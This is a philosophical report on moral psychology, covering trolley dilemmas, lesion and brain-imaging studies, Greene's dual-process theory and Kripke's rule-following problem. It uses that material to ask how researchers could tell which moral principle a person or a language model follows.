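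The slowing suggests that people who approve are doing something that competes with watching for digits. But if this were reasoning they needed to do to approve, we might expect some of them to fail under load and refuse instead. Kahane also considers the unchanged approval rate a failed prediction. However, people had as long as they needed, so the load may have delayed the reasoning without preventing it.

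Later experiments have given mixed results. Quinlan and Cohen report that Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) found that people under heavy cognitive load approved of the sacrifice less often when it would save five people, but that load had no effect when it would save 500. Tinghög and colleagues (2016) found that neither load nor time pressure changed how often people approved, and a small sample is unlikely to explain this result because they tested more than 1,400 people.

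Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer dilemmas immediately and then again after thinking. People approved of the sacrifice both times in about 74% of cases, and switched from refusing to approving in about 11%. Of the final approvals, 87.5% had been approvals from the start, so most of these people evidently did not need slow reasoning to correct a first impulse to refuse. However, about 85% of final answers were approvals, so the dilemmas probably provoked much less resistance than Footbridge does.

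### Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Brain damage, like ablation in a network, gives evidence about causes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, is necessary for normal social emotions such as compassion and guilt. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. All had been injured as adults, two by tumour surgery and four by a ruptured aneurysm. They had little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, and weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures, but their general intelligence was largely intact. The study compared them with 12 healthy people and with 12 people whose brain damage had spared the areas thought to be important for emotion.

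Everyone responded to 50 scenarios, of which 18 were nonmoral, 11 impersonal and 21 personal. If emotion helps produce moral judgments, the patients should approve of personal harms more often than other people do. If emotion only results from moral judgments, the patients should answer normally in all three kinds of scenario.

The patients answered normally in the nonmoral and impersonal scenarios. In the personal ones, their odds of approving were 2.81 times those of the healthy group (P = .04) and 3.30 times those of the other patients (P = .006).

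Eight of the personal scenarios were easy, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients rejected all eight, as did nearly everyone else. The groups differed on the other 13, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of approving in these scenarios were 4.70 times those of the healthy group (P = .05). If 40% of healthy people approved of an act, for example, an odds ratio of 4.70 would mean that about 76% of patients did. In each of these 13 scenarios, a larger share of the patients approved than of either comparison group.

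A separate group rated the acts in the easy and hard scenarios as about equally emotional. So the patients still objected to emotionally shocking acts, and differed from others only when such an act would also do a lot of good.

This pattern fits utilitarianism, since abandoning a baby for convenience does not maximise welfare. It also fits a constraint with a low threshold. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms they still knew, one in favour of maximising welfare and one against harming others. A person who relies on both norms is not a utilitarian.

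Six patients is a small sample, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) lists similar findings in other patients with ventromedial damage, in people with traumatic injuries to the frontal lobes, and in people with a form of dementia that affects the same lobes.

### Do the patients reason their way to approval?

The patients' decisions are good evidence that emotion contributes to healthy people's refusals. It is less clear whether they support the other half of the theory, that approving of a sacrifice takes effortful reasoning. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) reports that patients with ventromedial damage make these decisions faster than healthy people do. Kahane concludes that approval does not always take effortful reasoning.

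The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza also pointed out that the damage included a front part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that the 2004 study had linked to approval. If that area did the utilitarian reasoning, damage to it should have made approval rarer. Greene replied that the area helps people overcome an emotional reaction, and that the patients had little reaction to overcome. He attributed the reasoning itself to a neighbouring area that their injuries had spared. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza objected that the earlier imaging studies had not linked this second area to approval in difficult dilemmas.

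Greene's reply is coherent and testable. If the patients still use controlled reasoning to approve, watching for digits should slow them down, as it slowed healthy people. Kahane predicts that it will not slow the patients.

Damage elsewhere can have the reverse effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of sacrifices less often than healthy people did, and were more emotionally aroused during the task. This result is a poor reason to think that the hippocampus contains people's utilitarianism, and the ventromedial result is no better a reason to think that the ventromedial cortex contains their deontology. In both cases, the damage may have changed how strongly people reacted to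 the harm or how well they could imagine the scene. Either change could affect the verdicts of someone who follows a mixture of rules.

### What the dilemmas tested

Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas by the considerations that could support each choice. Only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones involved a conflict between better consequences and a duty. Quinlan and Cohen report that these ratings were of the dilemmas used with the six patients. If so, the percentages correspond to 5 of 11 impersonal dilemmas and 10 of 21 personal ones.

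Many of the other personal dilemmas involved self-interest. In one, a young architect is at a building site with a despicable boss and could push him off the building. Refusing to murder the boss doesn't show whether someone is a deontologist, because utilitarians would almost always refuse too. An average over all the personal dilemmas therefore mixes cases where utilitarians and their opponents disagree with cases about whether people would kill for their own convenience.

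Koenigs and his co-authors answered this criticism in 2008 by reanalysing the responses using only suitable dilemmas. The patients still approved more often than the comparison groups, so the unsuitable dilemmas did not create the effect.

But the reanalysis still relied on answers to the question "Would you … in order to …?" As the previous section explained, people are much less likely to say they would push someone than to think it permissible. A patient who feels little revulsion might say he would push the man because he expects no difficulty in doing it, even if he agrees with other people about whether it is right. Greene's studies asked instead whether an act was "appropriate", but that wording leaves it unclear whether participants thought the sacrifice was permitted or required.

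### Unfair offers

The Ultimatum Game is another way to test whether the patients are utilitarians. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the first player offers £2 out of £10. Accepting leaves the two players £10 better off in total, so a player who wanted to maximise welfare would normally accept.

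Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. According to *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008), these were the same patients who approved of more sacrifices. If they were utilitarians, they should have become more willing to accept a poor offer. *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* (Kahane, Wiech and colleagues, 2012) describes the rejections as vindictive and arguably deontological, since the patients gave up money to punish unfairness.

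Koenigs and colleagues explain both results by the patients' emotions. Patients with this damage usually have blunted social emotions, but they can become irritable and angry when someone frustrates them directly. They would therefore feel little compassion for an imagined stranger on a footbridge but a lot of anger at a real, insulting offer. This explanation is plausible, and it accounts for the patients' choices without assuming that they follow a general principle.

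This result is not a refutation, however, because the patients gave opinions about other people's lives in one study and played for their own money in the other. A convinced utilitarian could reject an insulting offer in anger and later regret it. A better test would ask the patients whether *somebody else* ought to reject such an offer. If they said yes, and did not think that punishing the person who made it would improve anyone's future behaviour, no utilitarian could accept their judgment.

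### Utilitarian answers that come easily

Kahane and colleagues argue that the earlier imaging studies compared answers that differed in two ways. Refusing to push the man is both deontological and intuitive, meaning that most people find it immediately compelling, while pushing him is utilitarian and counterintuitive. A difference in brain activity could reflect either contrast.

The utilitarian answer is sometimes the intuitive one. Kant, a deontologist, held that we must not lie even to prevent a murder, which most people find absurd.

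| | Utilitarian answer | Deontological answer |
|---|---|---|
| Killing one to save several | Kill (counterintuitive) | Refuse (intuitive) |
| Lying to prevent serious harm | Lie (intuitive) | Refuse (counterintuitive) |

Kahane and colleagues classified their dilemmas by asking 18 independent judges for unreflective answers, and counted an answer as intuitive if at least 12 judges chose it. (Kahane later gave the number as 13, but the original paper and *Cold or calculating?* (2013), which uses the same dilemmas, both give 12.) The deontological answer was intuitive in eight dilemmas, five of them from Greene's studies, and the utilitarian answer was intuitive in ten.

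Twelve out of 18 is a lenient standard, because about 24% of dilemmas would have met it in one direction or the other if the judges had tossed coins. But the classification seems to hold up with new participants. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* (2020) tested 20 people with this memory disorder and 20 without it, and both groups preferred the intuitive answer in both types of dilemma.

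Sixteen healthy volunteers then answered the 18 dilemmas in a scanner and rated how difficult each one was. They found counterintuitive answers more difficult than intuitive ones (P < .001), but utilitarian answers no more difficult than deontological ones (P = .81). Response times did not differ significantly in either comparison.

Brain activity also depended more on whether an answer was intuitive than on whether it was utilitarian or deontological. Counterintuitive answers were associated with more activity in several areas, including the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and intuitive answers with more activity in areas including the visual and premotor cortex. When the researchers compared all utilitarian answers with all deontological ones, no area was significantly more active for the utilitarian answers. Two were more active for the deontological ones: the posterior cingulate,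 and an area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet, which helps people think about others' intentions.

Kahane and colleagues also examined the cases closest to Footbridge separately. In these cases, the front of the anterior cingulate, part of the right prefrontal cortex and a few other areas were more active when participants approved of the sacrifice than when they rejected it. The researchers used two further comparisons to find out why.

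The researchers first compared approving of a sacrifice with refusing to lie. Both answers are counterintuitive, but only the first is utilitarian. If the extra activity had reflected utilitarian content, it should have appeared in this comparison, but it appeared only in the visual cortex. They then compared approving of a sacrifice with approving of a lie. Both answers are utilitarian, but only the first is counterintuitive. The extra activity appeared in the anterior cingulate, the right prefrontal cortex and two other areas, as well as the visual cortex. So most of the activity that seemed to reflect utilitarian judgment probably reflected going against a common intuition.

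Both comparisons set a killing case against cases of the other type, so the many other differences between killing and lying cannot easily explain why the activity appeared in only one comparison.

A more serious objection is that the people in the scanner may not have shared the judges' intuitions. Kahane considers the reply, on Greene's behalf, that people who refuse to tell a lifesaving lie may simply be following an unusually strong aversion to lying, so their refusal would be automatic after all. The difficulty ratings count against this, because participants who refused to lie found the decision harder than those who lied (P = .017). We would not expect that if they were following an overwhelming intuition.

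The study had only 16 participants, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between utilitarian and deontological answers. Their statistical threshold for brain activity also did not correct for the large number of locations tested. They found no extra activity in the dorsolateral area from the 2004 study, even when they looked there specifically, but with so few participants they may also have missed a real effect there.

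It also applies to their finding that people who gave more utilitarian answers about killing did not give more utilitarian answers about lying (r = −0.14), which agrees with the unpublished research mentioned in the previous section. In a sample of this size, a correlation of −0.14 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.4, so the finding is evidence against a strong general tendency towards utilitarian answers, but not against a weak one.

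### Greene's definition and two routes to the same answer

Greene uses "utilitarian judgment" for any judgment that favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophical commitments. This is his reply to the complaint that people who approve of pushing are not really utilitarians. The definition is functional, meaning that it classifies a judgment by the type of conclusion it supports, so a person with a low-threshold constraint makes a utilitarian judgment whenever the threshold is passed.

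Defining the term this way is acceptable and makes the experiments easier to interpret, as studies of why people accept or reject a particular kind of trade-off. But if the label does not imply that someone follows utilitarianism, finding the cause of a "utilitarian judgment" does not explain why anyone follows utilitarianism. *Brains, Trolleys, and Intuitions* (2015) makes a similar complaint about "deontological", which the experiments define so broadly that it covers any theory that isn't consequentialist. We can learn little about Kant's ethics in particular from evidence about such a broad category.

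The definition also does not specify whether people who approve of a sacrifice care about the five people or merely do not mind killing the one. *Cold or calculating?* found evidence of both. People who gave more counterintuitive utilitarian answers tended to score higher on psychoticism, a trait that involves low empathy and antisocial tendencies, and on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought.

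Conway, Greene and colleagues took up this question in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018). They used a method called process dissociation, which needs two types of dilemma. In one, the harm would produce the best outcome, such as killing one person to save five. In the other, it would not, such as killing one person to save five from bruises. The method estimates a person's concern for outcomes, U, and aversion to causing harm, D, from how often the person rejects the harm in each type:

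- U = (rejections when the harm is not worthwhile) − (rejections when it is worthwhile)
- D = (rejections when the harm is worthwhile) ÷ (1 − U)

Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, each reject half of the worthwhile harms, so a standard experiment would rate them as equally utilitarian. Anna also rejects 95% of the harms that aren't worthwhile, so her U is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and her D is 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91. Ben rejects only 60% of them, so his U is 0.10 and his D is 0.56. The extra dilemmas show that Anna is averse to harm but strongly influenced by outcomes, while Ben has little concern for outcomes and a weaker aversion to harm.

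Conway and his co-authors found that antisocial traits went with weaker aversion to harm but not with greater concern for outcomes. So antisocial people may approve of more sacrifices for Ben's reasons, while other people approve for reasons more like Anna's. This is a good reason to doubt that approving of a sacrifice reflects only callousness.

U measures how much outcomes affect someone's verdicts, but it still does not identify utilitarians, because most deontologists also think that outcomes matter. For example, one person might always maximise welfare, while another accepts a constraint against killing that no longer applies when five lives are at stake. If every worthwhile harm in the experiment saves at least five people, both will approve of all the worthwhile harms and reject all the others, so both will have a U of 1, the highest possible score.

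Quinlan and Cohen raise a different objection, that the method assumes people always give the welfare-maximising answer when concern for outcomes is at work. Someone who cares about outcomes but misjudges them will therefore receive too low a U.

They make a similar complaint about the whole research programme. In their view, classifying each answer as utilitarian or deontological assumes that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. They conclude that experiments that depend on these assumptions cannot test the theory and that the theory is unfalsifiable.

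Their review of the failed replications is more convincing than this conclusion. If the theory could not be falsified, the failure to find effects of load in 1,400 people would not count against it, and they clearly think it does. The theory also does not require people to be free of error. Random mistakes would usually make real differences between the two kinds of answer look smaller, not create false ones. A systematic confusion, such as the one between utilitarian and counterintuitive answers, is a much bigger threat.

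### What the damage could have changed

The best-supported finding about processes is that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people more willing to endorse serious harm for a greater good. The general claim that automatic processes produce deontological judgments and controlled processes produce utilitarian ones has much weaker support.

Suppose that before their injuries the patients accepted a constraint on intended harm with a high threshold, as well as an ordinary duty to keep promises. The damage could have changed their answers in at least four ways. First, it could have removed their squeamishness, so that they expected to be able to push the man while still thinking it wrong. Second, it could have lowered the threshold of the constraint. Third, it could have stopped information about intentions from affecting their verdicts. There is some evidence for this third possibility,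 since other studies have found that patients with ventromedial damage pay too little attention to intentions when they judge attempted or accidental harms. Finally, it could have turned them into utilitarians.

The table gives the answers that each change would produce, with the lowered threshold set at five lives.

| Effect of the damage | Is it wrong to push one to save five? | Is it wrong to push one to save two? | Is it wrong to break a promise for a slightly better outcome? |
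|---|---|---|---|
| Less squeamish about acting | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower threshold | no | yes | yes |
| Intentions no longer affect the verdict | no | no | yes |
| Now maximises welfare | no | no | no |

The main result fits all four rows, because in each one the patient could say that he *would* push the man to save five. The third row is especially easy to mistake for the fourth. A patient might keep the same constraint on intended harm but no longer recognize pushing the man as intended harm, in which case the damage would have changed the information available to the principle but not the principle itself.

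The Ultimatum Game result counts somewhat against the last row. A scan showing where the damage lies is compatible with all three of the other rows, so researchers would have to ask the patients more questions about right and wrong to decide among them.

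## Why knowing how a judgment is realised does not settle its principle

Each brain scan or lesion study fits several principles. Kahane and Shackel give reasons to doubt that even a complete account of the mechanism would leave only one, and Kahane develops some of these reasons further. They were writing about brains, but together their points make a general argument that also applies to neural networks.

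1. Utilitarians and deontologists share many capacities, such as counting the lives at stake. Finding the mechanism behind a shared capacity favours neither view.
2. Utilitarianism says that *only* well-being matters. Finding a mechanism that responds to well-being does not show that nothing else counts.
3. Someone who overrides an aversion to harming a person may be dismissing the aversion as irrelevant, or may think that it reflects a real reason which other reasons outweigh. These are opposed moral views.
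4. Judgments differ from one another in their content, for example *that pushing the man is wrong*. A researcher can match a process to a judgment only after ascribing the judgment on other grounds.

Knowing how a judgment is realised does not by itself settle which principle the judgment follows, but a discovery about mechanisms can make one principle more probable than another.

### Counting lives

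Researchers have often described people who approve of pushing the man in Footbridge as doing a cost-benefit calculation. But the calculation is only that five is more than one, and Kahane thinks people who refuse to push almost certainly make it too, because they know that more people will die if they refuse.

How much calculation a moral judgment takes depends on the question, not on the moral theory. In Kahane's examples, a utilitarian hardly needs to calculate whether to give a painkiller to someone in agony. Weighing deontological considerations can take more work, as when a man must decide whether to break a promise to a friend that conflicts with three promises to his daughter, if breaking it means lying twice.

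Kahane and Shackel consider the reply that utilitarian philosophers and ordinary people who approve of pushing both rely on a single mechanism that estimates total well-being. They answer that nobody has shown such a mechanism exists, since the brain might process harms and benefits separately. If it does exist, people who refuse to push presumably use it too. Comparing those who approve with those who refuse would then reveal what lets the estimate decide the verdict, which might be a threshold at which a constraint gives way.

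This part of the argument is convincing, but it covers only capacities that both sides need. A utilitarian doesn't directly need to know whether a death is a means to an end. If researchers changed only a network's representation of that fact and the verdict changed too, they would have evidence that the network does not follow utilitarianism. They would still have to rule out an indirect effect, because using people as means might frighten others, and a utilitarian would count that fear.

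### The word "only"

Utilitarianism claims that well-being matters and that nothing else does. Nearly every moral outlook includes the first claim. As Kahane and Shackel put it, utilitarian thinking is distinctive because it does not rely on any capacity other than estimating well-being.

Establishing the negative claim would take at least a thorough search for other mechanisms, because finding one does not rule out others. Such a search is more realistic in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can record and alter every component of the model. The search would also have to cover many kinds of prompt, because a component that responds to broken promises may be inactive while the model reads about trolleys.

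Even a wide search can miss exceptions. Suppose that some further consideration affects the verdict in 1% of prompts, and that researchers always detect it when it does. If they examine 300 prompts chosen at random, the probability that they miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no exceptions would therefore be good evidence that they are rare. But utilitarianism allows no exceptions, and a system's constraints may apply only in rare situations.

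The negative claim is much easier to refute, because researchers would need to find only one consideration that changes the verdict independently of well-being. Kahane suggests looking at cases in which seriously harming one person would make many others happier without saving them from anything. He knew of no study that had tried this, but predicted that far fewer people would approve of the harm than in Footbridge. If he is right, most people who would push the man are trying to reduce harm, not to maximise well-being in general.

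### Dismissing an aversion or outweighing it

Two imaginary people, Clara and David, both feel horror at the thought of pushing the man, hesitate, and then approve. Clara is a utilitarian. She thinks her horror is a leftover from evolution with no bearing on what is right, and she concludes that pushing is required because it maximises well-being. David accepts a constraint against killing, with a threshold of five lives. He thinks the man has a real claim not to be killed but that five lives outweigh it, so he concludes that pushing is permissible.

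Greene describes the brain as controlling or overcoming an emotional response. Kahane and Shackel point out that this description fits both a person who gives a harm no moral weight and one who gives it too little weight to decide the case. A scanner might show conflict followed by control in each person. The same ambiguity could arise in a language model. If researchers found a component that weakened the effect of a "harm" direction on the answer, they might call it suppression, but that label would not establish which kind of weighing the model had done.

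Kahane believes that most people who approve are like David. When surveys let people choose between calling pushing permissible and calling it required, those who approve almost always call it permissible. Other studies have linked approval to guilt and found strong emotional reactions after people approve. Kahane compares this with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save several captives by shooting one of them. Williams was inclined to think that Jim should shoot, but he complained that utilitarianism makes the decision too easy.

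Guilt is weak evidence here, because Clara grew up with the same moral training as everyone else and could feel guilty about an act she sincerely thinks right. The answers about permissibility are stronger evidence, but only about verdicts. Kahane also claims that the controlled processing, if it is evidence of anything, is evidence only of deontological deliberation. The brain activity alone doesn't support this interpretation any more than it supports Greene's. Asking whether pushing is required, or whether it would still be right if it saved only two, would be a better way to tell Clara from David.

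### Which judgment a process explains

According to Kahane and Shackel, this research tries to establish claims of the form "process X explains why people tend to judge that act Y is forbidden". Such a claim refers to a judgment with a particular content, which a description of process X does not supply. A participant who presses "no" may mean that the act is immoral, that it is illegal, or that she could not bring herself to do it. Researchers have to find out which she means before they can say what her brain activity explains.

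A probe depends on prior labels in the same way. If researchers train it on sentences that people have marked "wrong", it may find a direction in the hidden states that predicts those marks. The direction gets its moral label from the people who marked the sentences.

However, the requirement that ascription comes first is too strong if taken strictly, because discoveries about mechanisms can correct an ascription. Suppose a model's "wrong" answers turn out to depend on a component that is active whenever a text mentions statutes, arrests or courts. Researchers would have good reason to reclassify the answers as legal rather than moral judgments. They could do this only because they had interpreted the component by observing which texts activate it. Discoveries about mechanisms can therefore help researchers revise an interpretation, but cannot provide the first one.

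### Modular myopia

Greene, for example, proposed the modular myopia hypothesis to explain why people often object more to harm used as a means than to harm caused as a side effect. The hypothesis uses Mikhail's idea that the brain represents an act as a plan, with a main chain of events running from a bodily movement to the goal.

- Footbridge: move hands → push man → man lands on track → his body stops trolley → five survive.
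- Trolley: move hands → move switch → trolley turns → five survive.

In Trolley, the death of the person on the side track belongs on a side branch, because the plan would work without it.

Kürthy (2019), in *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, describes the mechanism Greene proposes. An automatic module checks the main chain in order, but not the side branches, and sets off an emotional alarm if it finds harm. Greene argues that the module is limited in this way because any act has countless side effects, and because leaving one branch and returning to it later would require a more sophisticated memory. The alarm therefore goes off in Footbridge but not in Trolley, where a slower assessment of harms and benefits decides the verdict.

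The hypothesis can also explain why people tolerate turning a trolley onto a looping track, even though the victim's body stops it from coming round and hitting the five. To notice that his death is a means, people have to keep track of two threats, the trolley on the main track and the trolley on the loop. The main chain is the same as in the ordinary Trolley case, so it triggers no alarm. In Greene's surveys, 81% approved of turning the trolley onto the loop and 31% approved of pushing the man.

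Another case fits Greene's account less well. A switch sends a second, otherwise harmless trolley into a person, and the collision trips a sensor that cuts the power and stops the first trolley. The harm is on the main chain, yet 86% approved of using the switch. Greene can answer that the module's alarm responds more strongly to personal force, but then checking the main chain for harm is only part of what the module does.

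Suppose the hypothesis is true anyway. People with this module would give verdicts close to those of the doctrine of double effect, although the module contains no representation of the doctrine and nothing that corresponds to permissibility or to a proportionately serious reason. This would be an important discovery because it would show that the verdicts do not come from consulting the doctrine.

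Even if the modular myopia hypothesis were correct, it would not show which principle people follow when they respond to whether harm is used as a means. Greene regards this sensitivity as an accidental by-product of a limited alarm system. Kürthy interprets the same mechanism differently. He argues that no simple cue could identify harm, because harm takes indefinitely many forms, and that the module would therefore need a rich conceptual description of each act, as the moral grammar programme predicted. He concludes that modular myopia is compatible with the programme and even reinforces its central argument, that moral judgment requires abstract principles.

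A person can also reason beyond the module's limits. She can work out that the man on the looping track is a means, even if her alarm does not respond to that fact. She might notice the pattern in her reactions and adopt double effect as her principle. Another person with the same module might decide, like Clara, that the alarm is morally irrelevant.

Sinhababu, in *Unequal Vividness and Double Effect*, proposes another candidate mechanism, in which people imagine intended harms more vividly than foreseen ones and so feel a stronger aversion to them. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, reviews several rival theories and observes that most treat the pattern as a by-product. But a by-product can still become a principle. Sinhababu's theory is meant to explain why people accept the doctrine, and they still accept it even if vivid mental images are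 the cause.

### Kripke's problem

The problems discussed so far concern how to find out which principle a system follows. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised the more radical possibility that there is no fact about which principle it follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the book as the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules.

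*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) restates his example. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition. She might answer that she followed a method, such as combining two heaps and counting the result. The sceptic can then ask the same question about what she meant by "count".

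A moral version is easy to invent. "Quutilitarianism" requires maximising well-being if fewer than ten thousand people are involved, and otherwise forbids killing anyone. It agrees with utilitarianism about every trolley case in this report. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking about a larger group, but there would always be other principles that differ from utilitarianism only in cases they had not tried.

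Kripke rejects the natural reply that the person means addition because she is disposed to answer 125, meaning that she would say it if asked. He objects that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a one. If her rule were whatever fits all her dispositions, it would include those answers, and they would not be mistakes. We can call them mistakes only if we already know that her rule is addition.

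Kripke applied the same reasoning to machines. An adding machine can handle only finitely many numbers, so its behaviour fits many functions. It can also break down when a gear slips or a wire melts. But an engineer could have wanted the gears to slip at that point, in which case the machine would be working correctly. Kripke concluded that whether a machine malfunctions depends on the program its designer intended, not on the physical machine alone.

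People readily describe language models as malfunctioning. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) starts from an exam question about why they could write eloquent essays but sometimes got basic arithmetic wrong. Those answers were wrong by the standard users cared about, which was correct arithmetic. It is harder to tell when a moral verdict is a malfunction. Suppose a model approves of a sacrifice when the prompt contains "1000 people" and refuses when it contains "a thousand people". The model might be applying a threshold but misreading the words, or correctly following a strange rule about numerals.

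Kripke's appeal to the designer gives little help here, because developers train a model on examples and guidelines and do not write its moral rule into the network. Even if they intended the model to respect a certain constraint, researchers would still want to know whether it does.

The same difficulty affects the distinction between competence and performance, on which the moral grammar programme relies. Calling an odd verdict a slip assumes a view about what the rule is. In *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, McNally and McNally examine the threat that Kripke thought these arguments might pose to Chomsky's linguistics.

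### Dispositions under better conditions

Defenders of the dispositional view reply that only some dispositions matter. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that a person who forgets to carry a one is also disposed to withdraw her answer when she checks it. Her rule is the one that fits the answers she would settle on after repeated checking. Scientists idealise similarly when they describe how a gas would behave if its molecules took up no space.

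Kripke responded that we cannot say which conditions are ideal without assuming which rule she is following. If "ideal" means "such that she gives the correct sum", the reply is circular. But we can describe conditions without mentioning the right answer. For the model that treats numerals and words differently, researchers could decide in advance to have it restate each story before it answers, and to repeat each question many times. If the difference disappeared, they could reasonably call it a slip.

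This works well for arithmetic, where checking nearly always makes answers converge. Moral reflection is a less reliable guide to the original principle. A person who thinks again about Footbridge may change her principle instead of discovering what it was, and a model may change its verdict just because someone keeps asking. Researchers would need evidence that extra checking removed errors and did not replace one rule with another.

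Dispositionalists can also break a large disposition into smaller ones. Someone who can add single digits, carry a one and move to the next column has the components of a method that applies to numbers of any length, even if she would die before finishing some sums. The sceptic can suggest odd interpretations of each component too, but it is harder to see what would make them as good as the ordinary ones. Computing quus requires a check for numbers of 57 or more, and if no part of her makes that check, there is a reason to ascribe addition to her instead. This suggests that the parts of a system can amount to tacit knowledge of a rule.

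### The answer from shared practice

Kripke reads Wittgenstein as giving a different answer, which *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises as the view that following a rule depends on public practice, communal agreement and shared standards of correction. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this view to computers, arguing that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

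But a language model's trainers do correct it, and its users challenge its answers and ask for reasons. Anyone who thinks this is too one-sided to count as taking part in a practice needs to explain what more is required. Tanswell and Berg (2025) defend a related position about mathematics, that a proof written by a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, even if people or computers check it. Their claim is about justification, though, and a proof could lack the right kind even if the system that wrote it followed rules.

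Shared practice would also do little to identify a moral principle. Almost everyone agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, so a community can correct someone who says 5. But people disagree about Footbridge, and a utilitarian and a deontologist can each find others who endorse their verdict. Shared practice may explain how "wrong" gets its meaning without showing which rule a speaker applies.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* concludes that a model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture the meaning of an expression. This is a reasonable warning against inferring a rule from a finite test set. It is less convincing as an objection to language models in particular, because children also learn "plus" from a finite number of examples. If Kripke's sceptic is right, there is no fact about what anyone means. Most philosophers would conclude that the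 sceptic is wrong, even if they disagree about why.

### Complete physical facts

Physicalists may object that a person's principles are not independent of the physical facts. If two people were physically identical and had the same surroundings and history, it is hard to see how one could be a utilitarian and the other not. The complete physical facts would then determine which principle a person follows, even if knowing only some of them reveals little about it.

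This is probably right, at least if Kripke's sceptic is wrong. The points about counting, the word "only" and overriding an aversion all concern partial evidence, so they do not show that a principle is anything beyond what happens in a brain or a network.

However, facts can determine an answer without revealing it. For example, anyone who has a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, can calculate all its internal activity for any prompt. But to identify the model's moral principle, researchers still need a theory that connects patterns of activity with contents such as "this death is a means".

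The weights may also not contain all the relevant facts. Many philosophers think that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings. If so, how training produced an internal signal may determine whether it represents *harm* or only the kind of sentence people use to write about harm.

### Greene's natural kinds

Greene has a more direct reply. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, he suggests that "deontology" and "consequentialism" name psychological natural kinds, which are categories that exist in nature and have an underlying structure, as water does. On this view, the theories of Kant and Mill each express part of a way of thinking that people have had for thousands of years. Philosophers have named these two ways of thinking without fully understanding them.

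Greene compares philosophers to the elders of a tropical people whose dictionary defines water as a clear, drinkable liquid. A young explorer finds ice on a mountain, discovers that it is a form of water, and shows it to an elder, who replies that it cannot be water because it is hard. The elder applies the dictionary definition correctly but is wrong about what water is. Greene argues that a judgment could likewise be deontological because of the psychology that produced it, even if it does not meet a philosopher's definition.

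If he is right, knowing how a judgment is realised could settle which principle it follows. Researchers would identify the two processes and classify each judgment by which one produced it, as chemists classify a sample by its molecules.

Water is a good candidate for a natural kind because samples of it share a structure that explains their behaviour. The evidence that utilitarian judgments share such a structure is poor. Patients with ventromedial damage reach these judgments quickly, while some healthy people reach them only after a struggle. The accompanying brain activity seems mostly to reflect going against intuition. Kahane and Shackel find it highly implausible that utilitarian judgments form a natural kind. They add that utilitarianism as an explicit theory is only a few hundred years old, and they expect history and sociology to explain much of why people believe it.

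Better experiments might still discover two natural kinds of moral thinking. This would be an important result, but it would not show which principle a person follows. Greene allows that a committed deontologist can make a "characteristically consequentialist" judgment, as the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson did when she accepted turning the trolley. A process she shares with Mill cannot distinguish her principle from his. We would still have to ask whether each of them thinks anything besides well-being matters.

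The proposal is harder still to apply to language models. If the natural kinds are particular processes in the human brain, such as an emotional alarm, a network without emotions could not make a deontological judgment even if it represented a constraint and applied it perfectly. If they are more abstract patterns of processing, researchers need to say which features of an act each pattern responds to and how it weighs them. That description would be very close to a principle, and the claim about natural kinds would add little to it.

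### Does a language model have a personal level?

The argument assumes that someone or something makes the judgments that the processes explain. In the human case, this is obviously the person. For a language model, the candidates include the network, a single conversation, and the character the model plays in it. These can have different principles, because a model's verdicts may change with the role it is asked to play.

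Interpretationists say that a system has beliefs if ascribing them is a good way to make sense of its behaviour. In Dennett's version, this means we can reliably predict the system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. By this standard, a character that applies the same constraint in cases about trolleys, mines and hospitals has a moral outlook, whatever happens inside the network. If its verdicts change with every rewording, there is no stable outlook to ascribe.

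Interpretationism makes the question manageable, but it hardly distinguishes following a principle from conforming to it. A huge lookup table could be just as predictable as a system that works out its verdicts. An interpretationist can either accept that the two are equally good candidates for having beliefs or add a requirement about internal organisation, which would make mechanisms relevant again.

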